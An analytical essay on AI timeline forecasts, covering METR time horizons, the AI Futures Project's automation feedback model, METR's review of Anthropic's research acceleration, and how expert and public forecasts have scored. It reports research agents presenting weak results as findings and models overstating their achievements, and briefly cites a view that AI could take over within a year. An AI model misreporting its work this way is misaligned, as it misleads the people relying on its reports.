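None of this answers the objection that nobody knows which point on the line corresponds to human-level AI. The If Anyone Builds It page, which uses perplexity as its example, also argues that nobody knows at what point on the line an AI becomes able to kill everyone, and that better algorithms may make the graph irrelevant before the line gets there. The book the page accompanies therefore doesn't try to predict a date.

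Erdil reaches a forecast by asking how difficult the tasks are. He thinks economists have repeatedly mistaken the AI of their day for AI in general. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers had specified for every contingency, and deep learning proved them wrong. A more recent example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu took 20% of tasks as exposed to language models, 23% of those as worth automating, and savings of about 15% on each. By Erdil's rough calculation, that gives a gain of

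0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

Erdil doesn't dispute this as an estimate for slightly better language models. He objects to keeping the 20% fixed, because he expects AI to learn to do many tasks that it can't yet do at all.

For those tasks Erdil started from the human brain, much as Moravec and Cotra did. He estimated that a brain does about 10^15 operations a second and about 10^24 by the age of thirty. Developers could already match both, and on most tasks the training data too, but they lacked learning algorithms as good as the brain's. Erdil assumed that finding such algorithms would take a total between the computation developers had already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, his upper bound for evolution, with every factor of ten in between equally likely. He expected the running total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers 3 of the 15 factors of ten and gives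 a 20% chance of finding them by then. He halved that to allow for errors in the model, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he thought the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10^36 operations, the same reasoning would give 50% before the halving. Davidson's method has a similar weakness, since its answer depends largely on the first-trial probability, which nobody can measure. But Erdil's method did well at predicting the order in which abilities would arrive. He expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement, because evolution had spent far longer improving perception and movement. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, while household robots have not appeared.

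### Does human working time solve the problem?

METR's scale seems to avoid the objection, because its unit means something outside the test. Any employer knows roughly what a month of a programmer's work is worth, while the worth of a given perplexity is unknown. If AI could reliably do month-long tasks in every office job, few people would deny that it was close to human-level for desk work.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks, one of which took experts nearly 24 hours, but thought it made little sense to rate a problem's difficulty for AI by how long it takes a person. The easy visual questions that the best models still get wrong support him, since people answer many of them in seconds. For software tasks, though, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, apart from the flat stretch. Marcus's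 objection is therefore stronger against using the scale for all work than against METR's own use of it.

METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate every job. The people it times are new to each task, and someone who knows the project would be quicker. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that they rarely involve working with others, using scarce resources carefully or facing consequences for mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That conclusion goes too far, because steady growth in the difficulty of the software AI can write is informative about jobs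 that consist largely of writing software.

The time horizon in one field can't simply be applied to others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used the same method in areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several factors of ten. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at the four-month rate, and HLMI would not arrive until that field caught up.

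### Real tasks inside AI companies

Since September 2026 OpenAI has published data on how often its coding agents succeed at work its researchers give them, and Google has released similar figures. These are the best available check on METR's scale. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. He also estimates these task lengths from METR's chart, using Epoch AI's index, on which five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Those estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

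A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the chart's trend implies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough detail to check this roughly. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's type drawn through each pair of figures, using the middle of each range as the task length, gives these horizons:

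| Month (2026) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the 80% figures are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them, but the later one agrees with Naam's. If the pattern is real, agents at OpenAI are succeeding at some longer tasks while still failing too often on short ones. METR's 50% and 80% trends have run in parallel, so a forecaster who knew only METR's chart would not have expected the two horizons to diverge.

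A single time horizon averages over different kinds of work, and some failures have more to do with the kind of work than with how long it takes. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR's November update included a few tasks that call for judgement and that no program can score. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff graded the results. Faisal reports that the staff found none good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a grade of "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a doubling time to this progress.

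## Extrapolating when AI speeds up AI research

A trend line for AI ability assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it about as strongly. That assumption fails if AI systems start doing AI research, because progress in AI then helps cause further progress.

Suppose a measure of AI ability takes four months to double. If better AI speeds up research so that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40. If each takes 10% longer, because researchers have used up the easy improvements or companies can't keep buying more chips, ten doublings take 64 months. Three doublings would take 10.8 months with the speed-up, 12 at a steady pace and 13.2 with the slowdown. METR's measurements are much too rough to distinguish these three cases, so a forecaster with good data can still be wrong by years.

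The speed-up from AI can also level off. A company whose AI writes all its code still has to choose experiments and wait for them to run. If AI never gets good at choosing them, research speeds up and then settles at a faster, steady pace, and forecasts that assumed a continuing speed-up will be too early.

### How the AI Futures Project models the feedback

The AI Futures Project published a model of this process in December 2025. It works as a loop:

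1. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms.
2. At some level of effective compute, AI becomes an Automated Coder, which means that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
3. Even before that, AI does a growing share of the coding, which speeds up research. AI also acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.
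4. Faster research improves algorithms more quickly, so effective compute grows faster and the loop repeats.

Nobody knows the number required for step 2. The group first set it using METR's time horizons. By August 2026 it thought this method had huge weaknesses, because it isn't clear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The group added two alternatives, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

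They like uplift best, and it has a simple version. If uplift is *u* now and *U* for an Automated Coder, and the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every *d* months, the wait is

d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5 months, which gives 5 × log2(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. Changing one input at a time has very unequal effects:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
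|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x uplift, as in the full model | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |

The threshold hardly affects the forecast here, but uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today can move the date by two years. The values used for this uplift, 1.04 and 1.2, come from a METR study of software developers, and Kokotajlo treats the lower one as roughly a floor.

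Kokotajlo was struck that the three ways of setting the threshold gave nearly the same date, even though he had guessed the inputs without working out the results first, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three methods differ only in how they set the threshold in step 2. The rest of the model, which turns the threshold into a date, is the same for all three, so an error there would make all three dates wrong.

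### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The group has often revised its dates, both earlier and later. The medians below are for different milestones, so only those for the Automated Coder can be compared directly.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
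| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which a fictional company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later. The post suggests reading the story as a fast case, at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

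The December 2025 model gave later dates because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The loop starts from that estimate, so a lower value delays everything after it. A randomised trial by METR (2025) also supported a lower estimate. Open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools made them faster.

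Early in 2026 the group checked its scenario against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The items in that average varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the authors predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
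- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon was at 104% of the pace of a corrected version of the group's original forecast, but 66% of the pace on the chart it had published, which contained an error.
- AI's effect on the speed of research was far behind.

The 65% also depends on averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Second Thoughts objected that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted and that the headline figure came mostly from measures with little direct connection to real-world ability. The scenario's side replied that revenue had since overtaken its prediction. The objection was a good one, because uplift drives the loop. The group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would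 run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slowed as the group expected.

By April the dates had moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite METR's revised test suite, three newly measured models and shorter doubling times as reasons. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months of his year-and-a-half shift.

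In August the new methods moved Kokotajlo's median to November 2027, while Lifland's stayed around 2030. The earlier model's estimate for a superhuman coder had been December 2028, but Lifland had chosen 2030, and he thought later events had supported that choice. So he again added time for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He still gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070.

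Three months later, Lifland and his colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Such a system has to do more than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's expectations had moved by at least two years. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest of several influences on the group.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and algorithms, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The rate went from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

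*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two cautions from METR. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. METR also thinks the index could understate the change if AI takes over more of the research.

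METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current speed-up, and that other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025. It found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about that, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

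Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the acceleration would give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

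METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Anthropic understated it despite a possible incentive to look fast, since it was about to sell shares. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

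### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would give about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.3 for a total acceleration of 1.4, and about 1.1 or 2.5 at the ends of METR's range for different methods.

Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. A speed-up that large would also have surprised others, such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, thezvi notes. If the true figure is 1.3, Greenblatt was right and the result is much less at odds with the model's forecast.

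The forecast may have missed partly because the model seems to have underestimated how fast AI was already improving. In August the AI Futures Project set the current growth of Epoch AI's index at 15 points a year. METR estimates that Anthropic's score on its own version of the index had been rising almost twice as fast for ten months, partly through models that nobody outside the company could test. The two indexes aren't identical, so the comparison is only approximate.

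For the November forecast, the group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7x speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
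| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Only the February date comes from a method that fully models how automation speeds up further progress. A date in late 2027 requires only that the new pace lasts, not an accelerating feedback loop, so doubts about such a loop don't undermine it. But the forecast depends heavily on about a year of unusually fast progress.

The February date deserves the least trust. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, filtering discards more than 96% of the runs, and the milestone date comes from the remaining runs, which are the most extreme. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

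A year of faster progress is compatible with very different futures. To assess whether AI has accelerated, Epoch AI fits seven kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a break in it and an exponential. Suppose the index was rising by 29 points a year in October 2026. If the burst is temporary and the old rate of 15 returns, the index gains 30 points in the next two years. If the rate stays at 29, it gains 58. If the rate keeps doubling every year, it gains about 126, more than eight years of progress at the old rate.

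### AI agents with research questions of their own

An AI can speed up its users without being close to replacing them, and two tests from 2026 suggest that models were still some way from doing so.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished conference papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one agent per paper. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits and access to the open web. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

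The agents did all the engineering without help but showed poor judgement. They tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted rejected every draft over dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

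Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI will transform the economy slowly, co-wrote the study. But the agents' own reviewers also rejected the work, so bias can't be the main explanation.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempts by recent models reached only 15% of that method's gain, and the models overstated what they had achieved. In separate experiments in August, agents run by the AI company Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method, although the better models chose better experiments and interpreted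 noisy results more sensibly.

None of this contradicts METR, whose interviewees at Anthropic said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. But it matters for the forecast, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed. The best counter-evidence is Halstead's report in August that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues would reply that checkable tasks leave out what their agents were bad at. But their agents ran on an older model than those Anthropic was using internally by October, so we can't tell from their tests how large the gap is now.

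### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than METR does. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

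In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that its small sample and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) separated speed from value, since people may use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing without it. A July note by METR (2026) considers what a surge in Anthropic's code output implies about research. The increase in code overstates the gain if AI writes wordier code, or if much of that code does tasks people would otherwise have skipped.

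Controlled studies, by contrast, can underestimate the speed-up. METR (2026) warned in February that its latest estimate was probably too low, because developers who expected the most from AI were less likely to take part or to submit the tasks where it would help most. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, from $150 in the original study.

Twelvefold productivity and a 1.7-fold speed-up can both be true. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, research as a whole speeds up by

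1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

With *k* = 12, this comes to 1.7 when *p* is about 45%. Making the AI infinitely fast at that 45% would raise the total only to 1.8. Any further speed-up has to come from AI taking over more kinds of work, so AI's failures at choosing and abandoning research directions matter more for the forecast than another rise in reported productivity. The calculation is crude because it ignores delays while experiments run and the way people reorganize their work around tasks that AI has sped up.

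### Updating and chasing

A forecaster should revise a date when new evidence is much more likely under one view than another, and only as far as that difference justifies. Someone who gave a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 has odds of 24 to 1 against it, so to think it as likely as not, they need evidence 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's report may be that strong as evidence that Anthropic has accelerated, since it matches Anthropic's own figures and METR saw the internal data. It is weaker evidence for AI's 80% share, which METR calls a guess, and weaker still for predictions about 2027, which also depend on the pace continuing.

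A forecaster doesn't have to adopt the model's 4%. Lifland had added time in August because he thought the model might be mistaken. But doubts about a model should widen the forecast in both directions, and his adjustment mostly moved it later.

It helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI was to progress at three times its earlier rate for a two-year period ending before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters said they would raise their estimate to 18%, while the experts would hardly change theirs. By that test the rejected papers give the superforecasters no reason to raise their estimate, though METR's findings about the pace of progress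 might.

In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time because of new measurements of a quantity he was already tracking. He also lowered the required time horizon because a new model was impressive. That second change is much closer to chasing the latest data point, since the next impressive model could justify lowering the horizon again.

Forecasters can also react too slowly. If they can predict that their next revision will be toward an earlier date, they should make it now. The group moved its dates earlier three times in 2026, which is mild evidence that it had been underreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many people who updated in November were catching up with things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He still thinks some overreacted, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, because small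 differences in an accelerating trend produce very different dates. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

Lifland and colleagues haven't reached a firm explanation of what went wrong in their model. The miss doesn't support straight-line extrapolation, because the old trend would have missed the acceleration too. It also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, since the same report is compatible with a single step up in pace. We should be able to tell these two possibilities apart during 2027. If AI's contribution is compounding, Anthropic's index should rise by clearly more than 29 points a year, and if AI has only sped up a fixed part of the work, the rate should level off.

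## How expert and public forecasts have scored

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a handful of people who study AI progress full time. AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and members of the public have also made predictions, and the dates for more than a hundred of those have passed. Hardly any were about human-level AI, so they mainly show who has overestimated or underestimated AI so far.

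### Survey dates since 2012

The most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from surveys of experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the median expert they polled in 2012 and 2013 gave high-level machine intelligence even odds of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts began its own series in 2016. It polls people who have published at leading AI conferences, and asks much the same questions each time:

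| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, even odds by | Years away | Full automation of labor, even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The dates in the first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and those in the last row come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Although AI Impacts published the newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, they reflect what researchers thought before nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

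Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people for the 2024 survey and that 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people with strong views about AI's future may still have been more likely to respond.

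Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, after moving by one year in the previous six. At least one of the two forecasts will be wrong by more than six years. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the added venues held similar opinions, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

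Yet the respondents hardly changed their dates for particular tasks. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a task that people already expect within ten years can't move thirteen years closer. Still, if researchers had learned something specific about what AI could do, their dates for tasks should have changed more. The distant date for HLMI looks more like a general impression of how AI seems to be going, which a single eventful year can change a great deal. The early end of the forecast was steadier, with respondents giving HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 in the first survey and by 2027 in the second.

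Each of the three surveys since 2016 has given an earlier date for HLMI than the one before. AI Impacts polls different people each time, so the trend doesn't show that any individual revised too slowly. But a reader who expects the next survey to give a date before 2042, the latest estimate, has no reason to use 2042 now. The change is also smaller over a longer period, because 2042 is back in the range that Müller and Bostrom's experts gave twelve years earlier.

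### What the wording does to the date

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The 17-year difference between the two question formats was larger than the 13-year shift in the forecast from one year's survey to the next.

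*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median person asked to name a year for even odds said 20 years, while the median person asked for a probability gave only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Both groups were answering the same question, and the published date blends their answers.

The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, and it persisted in December 2024, at 56 years. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but point out that the two questions came with different preambles. People forecasting full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That fits Robin Hanson's argument that people give later dates when they think about particulars. However, the same survey also asked the question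 he favours, how far the respondent's own area of AI had come. Projecting those answers forward put human-level performance 19 years away, earlier than the 24 years people gave when asked directly, so thinking about particular obstacles doesn't reliably lead people to give later dates.

Adamczewski showed that the date also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts averages the probabilities that respondents give for each year. Using the median respondent instead, and merging the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better, but he is much surer that summaries should show how far respondents disagree, because a quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1% and another quarter gave it more than 60%. AI Impacts had conceded in *What do ML researchers think about AI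 in 2022?* (2022) that leaving the answers about full automation out of the headline biased it toward an earlier date.

Polls from 2026 differ even more widely. In the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in April and May, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, again assuming that it comes before 2100. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October. In it, 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews counted any system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much less demanding definition than LEAP's, and its small online questionnaire is a weak sample. Early in the year, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction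 markets' central estimates were in the 2030s.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Nobody can score any of those dates yet. The best record of scored forecasts on shorter-term questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who forecast and debated in four stages. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

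By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. Four concerned what AI could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
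|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave every outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models caused all of them, and someone who wrongly expected the models to improve slowly would have missed all four. So the evidence for the experts is closer to that from a single question, or something like three to one. If the outcomes had been independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the products of the two columns.

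Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, and assuming that experts always underestimate progress would not have corrected their forecasts.

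Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This happened to make the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, which may largely explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. People who expect a field to advance are more likely to make a career in it, as the early dates forecast by researchers on general AI suggested. Experts' optimism about their own subject therefore reflects who becomes an expert as much as the subject's prospects.

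The Forecasting Research Institute also compared people with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

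The comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that either way of reasoning works for AI. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, since even people who expected too small a rise in scores were closer to the truth than a rule that predicted none. The trend rule could have done well there, but its overall score isn't evidence that it did.

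Members of the public did far worse than everyone else. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes them as "educated", but their typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile among the participants.

### A survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 a website called AI Digest invited people to forecast the following year. The 421 who took part came mostly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

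| Question | Value when forecasting | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
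| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast matched the result partly because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 24%, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a post on LessWrong, people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already passed by the end of 2024. Later respondents raised the median to 40%. The survey is therefore good evidence that informed people can forecast a benchmark score a year ahead after a jump has happened, but poor evidence that they can predict the jump itself.

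Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents gave. Those whose forecasts for Cybench were too low tended to say that the test looked hard instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to advertise skill at hacking. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because people reasoned that scores climb fast in the middle of an S-curve and expected models to be near the top by December.

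Extending the trend didn't produce accurate revenue forecasts. Many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three. That figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but even tripling the correct value of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. These forecasters were among the most bullish anywhere, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half.

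People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate over the year. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A forecaster may expect late dates because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores don't mean much. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil as two people who disagree about what high scores mean. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement, however many benchmarks the survey includes.

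### LEAP's first results

LEAP has polled AI scientists, economists, industry staff, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, and events have already made some of the others obsolete.

In a survey wave in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the forecast.

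A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look smaller. The hard section had only 15 problems, and when the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one, for a combined total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that total. This is a fair point about how noisy such a small test is, but the forecast was still too low, because it was for the best score and came to roughly two problems.

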